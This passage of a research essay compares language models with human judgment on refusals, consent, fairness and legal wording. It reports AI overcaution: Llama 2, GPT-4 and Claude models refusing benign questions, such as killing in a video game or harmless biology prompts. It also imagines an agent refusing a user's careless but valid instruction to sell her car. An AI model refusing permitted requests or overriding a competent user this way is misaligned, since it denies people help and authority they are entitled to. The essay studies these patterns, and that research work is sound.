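Röttger and colleagues attribute the wrongful refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question. If "killing" appeared in Llama 2's safety training mostly in requests that it should refuse, the model could have learned to refuse any request containing the word. They could not check this because Meta, Llama 2's developer, had not published the training data. The explanation fits Llama 2's failure to interpret "coke" as a soft drink when asked where to buy a can of it. Schröder's team found something comparable with the elder's beard, where similar wording outweighed a difference in meaning.

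Other refusals are harder to attribute to wording. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in safe settings and partly refused the last, though it usually recognized the setting. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it would not explain how to harm anyone in a video game or in real life. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, but hardly any other questions. An overcautious rule about privacy could explain this.

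The two questions in an XSTest pair are close in wording but far apart in meaning, and nearly everyone would agree about both, so XSTest doesn't test borderline cases either. Röttger and colleagues warn that although failing the test reveals a specific weakness, passing it does not prove a general strength. A model could answer all 250 safe questions and still differ from people about whether a true but humiliating newspaper story harms a councillor.

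### Almost no refusals, and 55 out of 60

Most current models do well on such tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models scored near the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests. Anthropic runs its own test of its Claude models, using sensitive but benign requests in seven languages. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with the system prompt from its consumer site. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5, released a few months earlier, were 0.59% and 1.54%.

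Results for particular subjects are similar. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate questions about elections and helped with 98.9% of permitted computer-security requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, helped with 88.7%. However, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate security requests than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

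A model that rarely refuses benign prompts overall can still refuse them often in one field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 55 of 60 trials (91.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25 (41.7%). Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, repeated five times, so it is weak evidence about biology questions in general. Some models' refusal rates also depended heavily on framing. Across all the test's prompts, including harmful ones, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% under the standard framing and 86.7% under another, while Opus 4.7 refused at least 94% under every framing.

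### Refusing without judging

A developer's cautious policy may lead a model to refuse a request that it classifies as harmless. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question and one of them would misuse the answer. If an answer gives each of the other 999 people 1 unit of benefit and the misuse would do 10,000 units of harm, answering everyone does 9,001 units more harm than good. The developer should then have the model refuse, although each person who asks is 99.9% likely to be harmless. For the same reason, a pharmacist may refuse to sell a strong painkiller without a prescription, even to a customer they don't suspect.

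Anthropic describes such a policy. Its filters for Fable 5.1 allow users to look for security flaws in source code but block searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to work without the source code. The company acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for the blocked searches, but says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable. Anthropic measured the refusal rates of 0% and 0.34% with these filters off, so some users will meet more refusals than those figures suggest.

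System prompts provide further evidence that refusals reflect more than a model's concept of harm. Anthropic's consumer system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but it also made the model refuse more benign requests. Llama 2 refused far fewer safe questions without its original system prompt. The trained weights stayed the same in both cases. The prompts may have changed how the models interpreted some requests, but they are at least as likely to have changed how cautiously the models acted on the same interpretation.

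In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference inside pre-2025 chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each point they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

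At the end of the request, the activations for wrongly refused requests were closer to the harmless cluster, but by the end of the whole prompt they were closer to the refused cluster. The earlier activations therefore seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers another explanation, that the later activations also represent harmfulness and the model has misjudged these requests.

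To decide between the two explanations, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the network's average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones, and extracted a refusal direction from the later point. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

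This is good evidence that these models could refuse a request while representing it as harmless. The harmfulness direction varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did, so it may combine several concepts. Whether models store morality along a single dimension of harm is a separate question. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and trains models to make the two directions move together. If that works, refusals will indicate more reliably what a model represents as harmful, but errors in that representation will also lead more directly to wrong refusals.

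The experiments don't show where models draw the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues built their clusters from clear requests already labelled harmful or harmless, and a direction that separates clear cases can divide doubtful ones almost anywhere. Their question was also so broad that an honest answer about a recipe using a sharp knife would be that it could cause harm. To compare a model's boundary with people's, researchers would need to ask separately how much harm a doubtful request is likely to do and whether an assistant should answer it.

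The answers would still depend on what counts as harm. On the simple counterfactual account, an assistant does no harm by giving a malicious person information he would have found elsewhere. Anthropic's reviewers reasoned similarly about some of Fable 5.1's answers on how abusers groom children. They judged that these answers gave offenders no meaningful help because child-protection literature already contains the same detail. This reasoning is sensible for information that is already widely available, but it raises the problem of Alice and Eve again. If two assistants would each give the same dangerous answer, each developer can say that the other's assistant would have given it anyway, and on the simple account neither assistant does any harm.

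## Consent

A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits an assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation. Having sex with someone, entering their home and selling their belongings also require their agreement. But saying yes is not always enough, since few people would let a surgeon rely on the word of a patient delirious with fever. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) write in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* that philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists generally hold that only autonomous consent is valid.

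The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* defines autonomy as an individual's capacity for self-determination. For a patient deciding about surgery, this means understanding the options, weighing the reasons for them, and choosing according to the patient's own values. According to the bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum, the duty to obtain consent from competent patients and research participants comes from respect for autonomy.

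The received view is ambiguous, because someone can have an ability and not use it. A person who can work out 24 × 7 may guess instead. Likewise, a competent adult may agree to surgery on a whim. On many philosophical accounts, this would count against her consent. Although she need not choose the best option, she must reach her decision in a suitably rational way or on the basis of her own values. On a less demanding view, her consent is valid as long as she could have decided that way.

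### Marvin says yes without thinking

To find out which view ordinary people hold, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers wrote three versions of a story about Marvin, who says yes when his doctor offers him elective surgery for ankle pain. In one, Marvin is a capable adult who thinks the offer over carefully. In another, he is just as capable but doesn't think about it at all. In the third, he is incapable of weighing pros and cons. They wrote parallel versions about sex after a date and about letting the police search a home. Each participant read one story and rated three statements from 1 to 7, such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent". The researchers reversed the scores for negative statements and averaged the three ratings.

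They ran two further experiments. One kept the surgery but specified Marvin's mistake, which was acting on impulse, giving in to friends, failing to inform himself or following a superstition. It also specified that surgery was the wrong choice for him whenever he failed to think. In the other, Sam visits Jessica, a hospital patient, and asks if he can sell her precious diamond bracelet. He wants the money and suspects that she will regret it.

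| Experiment (participants analysed) | Thinks it over | Could, but doesn't | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex and police search (364) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with specific failures (384) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet (153) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two experiments, people rated consent lower when someone was unable to think, but not when he failed to think. They did notice the carelessness, since in the first experiment they were less inclined to say that the careless person had made the right choice (4.19, against 5.05 for the careful one). The slight rise in consent ratings, from 5.98 for the careful person to 6.38 for the careless one, is odd because thoughtlessness shouldn't improve consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants took the story's emphasis on Marvin's carelessness as a hint that his consent was defective, and used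 the top of the scale to reject it.

The evidence that carelessness has no effect on judgments of consent is weaker than the evidence that incapacity has one. In the second experiment, a statistical comparison only weakly favoured carelessness having no effect, and the version of Marvin who failed to inform himself seemed to score closer to the incapable version. In the bracelet story, ratings fell by about a point when Jessica didn't think, but participants also doubted that she was able to think, although the story said she was. One wrote that surgery itself "is a lot to handle". Participants may have treated her poor decision as a sign of impaired capacity.

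On average, people leaned towards saying that even the incapable Marvin had consented, rating his consent above 4, the middle of the scale. Only the heavily medicated Jessica's consent scored clearly below 4. The first two experiments therefore show what makes people less inclined to call consent valid, but they do not show many people judging it invalid.

### The bicycle and the reward points

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers found that people often think someone who agreed because of a lie has still consented, even when the lie concerned something as serious as a sexual partner's HIV status. This conflicts with the dominant philosophical view, on which a lie about anything material to the person's decision invalidates consent.

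One of her experiments compared two lies told to a customer who makes a purchase mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is really a camera, which is a lie about the essence of the transaction. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but falsely says that it earns points. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports the average ratings on a seven-point scale. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer (6.31 against 5.46), yet they rated him as consenting more when told that lie (4.72 against 3.68).

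Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people see consent after a lie because the deceived person can still reason and could have checked the facts. That may explain why people still see so much consent after a lie, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two versions, because the customer's abilities are the same in both. Arbel proposes that people separate consent to the thing itself from consent to the terms, and that only a lie about the thing itself greatly reduces the consent they see. If Arbel is right, many people should say that the tenant consented, because her visitor did read the meter and his hidden errand for the landlord resembles the lie about points.

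### Three models and a careless patient

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave the first capacity experiment to four models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b. They asked each model for 200 numbers-only responses. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers about sexual consent, so they dropped that model.

All three remaining models rated consent lower when the person could have reflected but didn't than when the person did reflect. GPT-4 rated it lower still when the person was unable to reflect. The other two models did not reliably distinguish between a person who was able to reflect but didn't and one who was unable to.

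The models' overall consent ratings also differed. People's ratings averaged 5.70, GPT-4's 6.18, Gemini Pro's 4.20 and Llama 2's 2.22. Llama 2's ratings leaned against consent even when a capable adult had thought carefully and said yes. Almeida and colleagues' preprint attributes the 4.20 to Claude 2.1. This must be a slip, because the tables leave Claude out and the mean of Gemini Pro's averages in its three settings (4.66, 4.58 and 3.44) is about 4.2. Almeida and colleagues (2024) later published the study in *Artificial Intelligence*.

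No model's ratings correlated significantly with people's across the nine combinations of setting and capacity. The correlations were 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.39 for Llama 2 and 0.13 for Gemini Pro. With only nine points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, and GPT-4's confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.90. GPT-4's ratings may therefore have followed people's fairly well or hardly at all. The drop for unexercised capacity is better evidence of a mismatch, because it appeared in all three models and is based on many more responses.

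The averaged ratings also may not accurately reflect judgments about consent. People answered the three statements about consent fairly consistently (0.74, where 1 is perfect), but GPT-4 (0.63), Gemini Pro (0.53) and Llama 2 (0.23) were less consistent. Two of the statements were negative. A model that ignored the negation and answered 6 to all three would score 6, 2 and 2 once those two were reverse-scored, an average of 3.33, even though it treated each 6 as indicating consent. Such errors could explain some of the low ratings.

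### Exaggerated effects and borrowed reasons

Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments, including one on consent. Among the experiments for which they calculated a correlation, GPT-4 matched people worst on consent. The correlation was much higher, for example, on when a doctor may deceive a dying patient about her son (0.96) and on whether someone has broken a rule (0.92).

Where models did show the human effect, they often exaggerated it. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 said every time that Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally and never that he helped it intentionally, whereas people were divided on both. In a study of hindsight, people judged an accident more probable once they knew it had happened. Knowing the outcome shifted people's judgments by at most 0.83 standard deviations, but the shifts ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 for every model except Gemini Pro, which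 gave few valid answers. Part of the exaggeration arises because the models' answers usually varied less than people's, and the same difference in points equals more standard deviations when answers vary less.

The rule-breaking experiment varied whether an act violated a rule's wording, whether it violated the rule's purpose, and whether that purpose was morally good or bad. Violating a good purpose made people about 2 points more inclined to say the rule had been broken, while violating a bad purpose had little effect. Every model also gave good purposes more weight. Among people, however, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how bad each participant thought the conduct was. The difference remained for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so moral evaluation seems to have affected their judgments in a different way. Only Gemini Pro reproduced the full human pattern of significant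 effects, even though its correlation with people was much lower than GPT-4's (0.62 against 0.92).

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also judged causes differently from people. In one scenario, Billy enters a room against orders while someone else is there, and a motion detector goes off. If the detector needs two people to go off, people blame Billy's presence more than if he had been allowed in. If one person is enough, they blame his presence less than if he had been allowed in, presumably because the alarm would have sounded without him. The two models blamed the rule-breaker more in both situations.

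### Eight newer models and two lies

Arbel gave the story about the customer to eight models available in 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each answer came from a fresh session, so a model's answer about one lie couldn't affect its answer about the other. In half of the runs, the model answered as one of 202 invented Americans, each with details such as age, income, religion and politics.

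When playing these characters, the models on average rated the lie about points as more important (6.41 against 5.00) and rated consent higher after it (2.42 against 2.08). Seven of the eight models showed each effect. Arbel describes seven as reproducing both, but only six did. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a strong effect on importance but did not show the effect on consent, so the model that did not show the effect on importance must have been a different one. Without the characters, seven models showed both effects.

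If each model chose a direction by coin toss, at least seven of eight would match people about 3.5% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but they learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent models.

After the lie about points, people leaned towards saying that the customer had consented, while the models leaned heavily towards saying that he had not, even though both averages had moved in the same direction. People's average rose from 3.68 to 4.72, crossing the middle of the scale. The models' average rose about a third as far and stayed near the bottom.

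In Arbel's two other experiments, models again matched the order of the human effects better than their size. People rated someone who skipped a precaution 4.98 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. The precaution's cost had a small effect that was not statistically significant. Models playing characters also gave more weight to common practice than to cost, but both effects were larger than in people, at 9.71 points for common practice and 4.41 for cost. By contrast, models understated the difference between the two lies.

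The remaining experiment collected ratings from both lawyers and the public. In its scenario, a company promises a customer no fees, but the small print allows it to charge $2.99 for each payment. Both groups and every model rated the likelihood that a court would enforce the fee higher than the customer's consent to it, and rated the fee's fairness lowest. Five of the eight models were closer overall to the public than to the lawyers, but that majority is too small to be statistically reliable. On consent alone, the models' average rating was about midway between those of the two groups.

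### Why the replications disagree

Almeida and colleagues concluded that no model followed the human pattern for consent, while Arbel concluded that most did. Part of the disagreement comes from how they scored the models. Arbel counts a model as aligned if its ratings move in the same direction as people's when the story changes. By that standard, GPT-4 passes one part of the capacity experiment, because it rated the incapable person's consent below the reflective person's, as people did. If Arbel had required the newer models to match people's level of consent, they would have failed. The standard is also hard to apply to the main human finding about capacity, because people's ratings did not fall when a capable person failed to think, so there is no direction for a model to match.

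The newer models may simply be better. The models Arbel tested were about two years newer and could explain their answers, whereas Almeida's had to reply with only numbers. But the two studies used different stories, so their results can't be used to compare old and new models directly. No one seems to have published a replication of the capacity stories on models from 2025 or later.

The newer models may also have been trained on text about Sommers's results, which appeared in the *Yale Law Journal* five years before Arbel's study. Arbel argues that separate sessions and random assignment guard against memorisation, but these precautions only stop a model from coordinating its answers. A model that had learned that people see more consent after a lie about points could apply this in every session, even though its ratings were much too low for it to have been repeating the published averages.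 But a model can match people without memorisation. GPT-4 closely matched people on the deception experiment, which was still in manuscript when Almeida's team ran it.

Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have relied too much on the person saying yes. This could explain GPT-4's high ratings, but not those of Llama 2, which leaned against consent even though the person said yes. It also does not explain the newer models' results, because the deceived customer agrees to the purchase in both of Sommers's versions.

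A closer fit to scholarly doctrine would explain more of the results. Scholars who require an exercise of autonomy should rate the thoughtless Marvin's consent below the thoughtful Marvin's, and all three of the older models did. Scholars who say that material lies invalidate consent should give both of the clerk's lies low ratings, as the newer models did. Arbel argues that a model that reproduced doctrine would give lower consent ratings after the lie that matters more, but the opposite happened. Legal doctrine is less uniform than this, however. The article cites an American restatement of tort law under which consent is ineffective if someone obtains it by misrepresenting the essential character of the act. A model could learn the special importance of essential lies from legal writing as well as from ordinary talk. Sommers also suggests that common sense may have influenced the law,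 which would make the two sources harder to separate.

Post-training, rather than doctrine, could explain some of these results. Developers train assistants to be careful about consent, and Arbel speculates that this lowered the newer models' ratings. Such caution would explain why Llama 2 gave a low rating even to a thoughtful adult's consent, which scholars would accept. It fits the low ratings better than doctrine does, but it fits the order of the older models' ratings less well. Neither explanation fits GPT-4's high rating for people who could not reason at all.

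### One pear tree, several versions

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same models new stories that combine both experiments. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour Owen whether she may cut down his pear tree. In three versions, he says yes after thinking it over, without thinking, or while delirious with fever. In two more, he says yes because she lies to him. In one of these, she tells him she will only prune the tree. In the other, she cuts it down as agreed, but he agreed only because she falsely promised him the wood. In a final version, Owen says nothing but unlocks the gate and helps her carry the ladder.

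Members of the public and specialists in law and ethics would rate every version. The researchers would then test current models and Llama 2, whose weights are public, on these stories and the original ones. Where possible, they would test a model before and after post-training, a comparison Arbel also recommends.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Newer models are better | Current models match the public on old and new stories, and Llama 2 on neither |
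| Models have read the published results | Models match the public on the original stories but not on the pear tree |
| Models rely on an explicit yes | Ratings barely fall with fever or lies, but fall when Owen only unlocks the gate |
| Models follow scholarly doctrine | Ratings fall for the thoughtless yes and for both lies, and are closer to the specialists' than the public's |
| Post-training makes models cautious | Ratings are lower after post-training in every version, even when Owen thinks it over |

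More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model, so comparing each version before and after post-training would be especially useful. If a model already rated the thoughtless yes below the thoughtful one before post-training, it must have learned the distinction from text. If only the overall level of its ratings fell afterwards, caution would explain the level and pretraining would explain the order.

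The models should also rate how capable Owen is. People rated Jessica's consent lower when they doubted her capacity, and a model might take a thoughtless decision as a sign that someone cannot think. It would then share the public's concept of consent and differ only in what it inferred about the person. Almeida's 2023 models answered the original experiment's questions about both capacity and consent, so the data to check this for them should already exist.

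### When a model sides with the scholars

A model that rates agreement given without thought as the scholars do is wrong if the question is what most people would say. Some legal questions are similar. Arbel distinguishes standards that depend on what ordinary people understand, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, from standards that set a norm regardless of common opinion. Consent mixes the two, because courts consider both what people understood and what they were entitled to rely on, and a survey can answer only the first question.

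The model's departure from the majority doesn't prove it wrong about whether consent is really valid. Almeida and colleagues point out that differing from people can be an improvement where human judgment is biased, as it may be in hindsight. But nobody has shown that the public's view of consent is a bias, and calling the other view scholarly doesn't make it correct. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a University of Oxford talk abstract, argues that the ordinary concept of valid consent is relevant to ethical theory.

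The bracelet experiment suggests a reason to take the public's view seriously. Sam sells the bracelet online to Melanie, who doesn't know how he got it. When Jessica was capable but didn't think, people strongly condemned Sam for selling it, yet 57% said Melanie was now its rightful owner. When Jessica was incapable, only 21% did. People could therefore object to Sam's conduct without treating Jessica's consent as invalid. If thoughtlessness invalidated consent, innocent buyers could lose what they had paid for, and others could overrule any competent adult who decided carelessly.

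Scholars can reply that a yes given without thought does little to express what the person wants, and that doctors should not act on it because a medical mistake may be permanent. They could also accept a lower standard of consent for selling a bracelet than for an operation. The public may already make a similar distinction, but the slightly lower ratings for the uninformed Marvin are too uncertain to establish this.

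A model's answer to "Did she consent?" is therefore hard to assess without also asking the model what should follow from that answer. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to sell her old car, and the agent can see that she hasn't thought about it. If the agent says her consent is defective but sells the car anyway, it differs from most people mainly in how it uses the word "consent". If it refuses to sell, or tries to get the car back from the buyer, it denies her an authority over her property that most people think she has. It could ask her whether she is sure, but if she says yes again without thinking, it still has to decide whether her answer counts.

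## Fairness and other disputed terms

People disagree about careless consent because the case is doubtful, but they can disagree about fairness even when the case is simple and everyone knows the facts. Suppose Ada, Bela and Cleo earn $180 for clearing a garden. Ada worked for 10 hours, Bela for 6 and Cleo for 2. Dividing the money equally gives them $60 each. Dividing it by hours worked, at $10 an hour, gives them $100, $60 and $20. If they owe $40, $60 and $80 in rent, dividing it by need gives them those amounts. Bela gets $60 under all three methods, so if a test covered only her share, people who favored different methods would all give the same answer.

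Whether people consider pay fair can also depend on how the hours were set. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) classifies people by how they redistribute two workers' earnings. Egalitarians equalize the earnings however the difference arose, and libertarians leave the earnings unchanged. Meritocrats redistribute more when chance played a larger part, and equalize the earnings when the difference is due entirely to luck. A meritocrat might therefore accept Ada's $100 if everyone chose their own hours, but not if they drew lots for their hours.

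Each principle has critics. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) lists several objections to strict equality, including that it ignores people's responsibility for their choices. A strict egalitarian must also prefer giving two people 1 each to giving them 1 and 10, although the equal split makes nobody better off. Giving priority to hardship avoids that result, but Ada could complain that it ignores her extra work.

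In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts of this kind essentially contested. People use them to praise something complex, but disagree about how much each of its parts matters and know that they disagree. Ada can give good arguments for payment by effort and Cleo for payment by need, and a dictionary definition of fairness won't resolve their disagreement. Gallie thought such disputes were part of using the concept properly. Both women can answer without hesitation, since each may regard her own division as a clear case of fairness.

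The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described another source of disagreement, which he called open texture. A rule's general words have a core of settled cases, but lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, so the words leave some later cases open. His example was a ban on vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, ask whether it also covers skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. Fairness can be open-textured as well as contested. Even if Ada, Bela and Cleo agree to pay by the hour, they may not have decided whether the hour Ada spent driving to the garden counts.

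### A clock, a lamp and a rug

Economists have turned several ideas of fairness into exact tests. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. With cash, only equal shares pass, because everyone prefers more money to less. When people value goods differently, a division can satisfy envy-freeness or equality without satisfying both. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates this with three goods and two people. If the goods are a clock, a lamp and a rug, Ana might value them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben at 35, 40 and 25.

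| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana, Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Lamp | 45, 40 | No envy |
| Rug | Clock | 35, 35 | Perfect equality |
| Clock | Lamp and rug | 45, 65 | The most for whoever has least |
| Clock and rug | Lamp | 80, 40 | The highest total |

The first two divisions leave one item unused. In the equal division, Ana envies Ben because she values his clock at 45 and her own rug at 35.

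Hosseini and Khanna took ten such problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe that people had already answered. They posed each problem 100 times to four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and asked for the fairest division.

One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money. The first person values the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If they take the first, second and third goods respectively, their values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of human respondents proposed this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while the other two models never did. The third person still envies the first, because she values the first good at 50. Giving her the money instead would remove the envy but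 leave the values at 45, 40 and 50. Only 12.7% of human respondents proposed that, so apparently many of them would accept envy to achieve equality.

In another problem, people's most common answer, at 32.6%, was the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o gave that answer once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. However, when Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal one more than 80% of the time, so they had probably failed to find it before rather than rejected it. The models' explanations often described handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces an equal division. Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal division even from a menu, which is better evidence that they applied a different standard.

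Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a far larger set of randomly generated problems, but did not compare them with people. They used a weaker test of envy, which ignores one item in the other person's share. When told to divide goods fairly, the models reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value, but scored only 17% to 36% on average on the envy test. A standard algorithm scored 100% on the envy test and still reached 86% of the highest total. Changing the story from objects to heirlooms or office machines made little difference. GPT-4o and Gemini did better when the prompt stated the envy test mathematically and left out the word "fair". Cookson and colleagues infer that the word led the models to mix the requested test with their prior notions of fairness.

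### A pirate's share of the treasure

Newer models have been stricter than people when judging their own share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 150 people who had each imagined being one of four pirates and judged ten divisions of a treasure. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him. That is more than his proportional share of $59, a quarter of the total, but he may still prefer another pirate's pile. The researchers gave seven models the same 1,500 questions in the same order.

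The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, scored 61%, below Phi-4, a much smaller model with 14 billion parameters. Because of the noise ceiling, no model could have scored 100%. Models and people agreed most on very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with each other. People accepted shares that met only the weaker standards of fairness about half the time. The models with the most advanced reasoning almost never accepted those shares, but they accepted envy-free shares almost every time.

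The models seem stricter than people, but how much stricter depends on the question. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the answer was yes 73% of the time for people and 30% for GPT-5.6 Terra. When they asked whether the pirate wanted to swap, and counted keeping the share as judging it fair, the figures were 31% and 26%, which narrowed the gap from 43 points to 5. Neither question measures only fairness, since a person can accept an unfair share to avoid a quarrel, or decline a fair one because another pile contains something better.

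When a swap would benefit both pirates, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. But a substantial share of people were sometimes generous, making swaps that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

Han and colleagues had a model classify the written reasoning behind each answer from three other models. When the pirate knew only his own share, the reasoning was mostly about whether he had at least a quarter of the total value. When he could see everyone's share and had to decide on a swap, the reasoning was mostly about his own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A single model can therefore use several standards of fairness, and how a developer phrases the question may determine which one it uses.

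These results don't conflict with the earlier finding that models put total value ahead of envy. In their main experiments, Hosseini and Khanna and Cookson's team both asked 2024 models to create a division for other people, whereas Han's team asked mostly newer models to judge their own share. None of the three studies included hours worked or need, so they can't show how a model would divide the $180.

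### One answer where people give several

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a language model applies one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. Readers would disagree about whether some passages in the Bible count. A yes or no from the model hides this disagreement, and nobody has to defend the interpretation behind the answer.

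Gur-Arieh and colleagues' March 2026 paper is conceptual, so the evidence comes from the studies it cites. On hate speech, it cites Melis and colleagues and Fasching and colleagues, who found that different models had different implicit definitions. A platform could therefore change its moderation policy just by changing its model. But this finding concerns differences between models, and users who consulted several would encounter more than one definition. A study by Lu and colleagues is more directly relevant to how models compare with humans. It found that models confidently labelled text as offensive or not where human annotators sharply disagreed.

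For *democracy* and *free speech*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an earlier version of Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. The revised study put 200 kinds of request, such as writing an essay, to 27 models on 155 topics. It broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The measure of variety was

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

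where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Four equally common groups give a D of 4. If one group has 85% of the claims and three others have 5% each, D is only about 1.8, although there are still four groups.

Wright and colleagues found that variety had generally increased among models released between late 2022 and 2025, but every model was still less varied than a set of web pages from an ordinary search. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and letting models draw on search results increased variety. These findings support the worry about narrow answers more than the worry about collapsed meanings, because two essays on free speech could share a definition but make entirely different claims, one about protest and one about broadcasting. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, similarly found that leading models often reduce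 a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

The rules that companies write for their models can also be read in several ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios. The models disagreed about what counts as benefiting humanity in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues treated this as inconsistency and proposed tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects several reasonable moral positions, and that unanimity would be more worrying because it would hide the choice between those positions. The disagreement alone can't show which view is right, because a model may also differ from the others by mistake.

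### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Judges often have to decide what a disputed word would mean to ordinary people. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT in an American case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, reasoning that such models learn from a vast range of ordinary writing. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged, about 30 for each dispute. They asked 15 models about every dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or by asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered.

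Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Some of the wordings contained double negatives, which people also find hard. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, only 33% of the combinations were consistent. GPT-4, the strongest model, was more consistent, giving the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Three models gave the same verdict for every dispute when asked the basic question.

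GPT-4 also came closest to people. On the basic question, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people said the loss was covered (R² = 0.60). With the best possible cut-off, they predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one of the cases GPT-4 got wrong, an artist fills her bath with paint, which leaks and damages the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

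People could also answer that they couldn't decide, which is the natural response to a borderline case, but the models had to choose, so the comparison left that response out. Most of the models were also small, and some had no post-training. According to Schneider and Anastasopoulos, leading models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones in later tests, but could still give implausible verdicts. They suggest that a judge could use a model to generate arguments on both sides, then assess those arguments without the model's help.

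### Which feeling, and which value?

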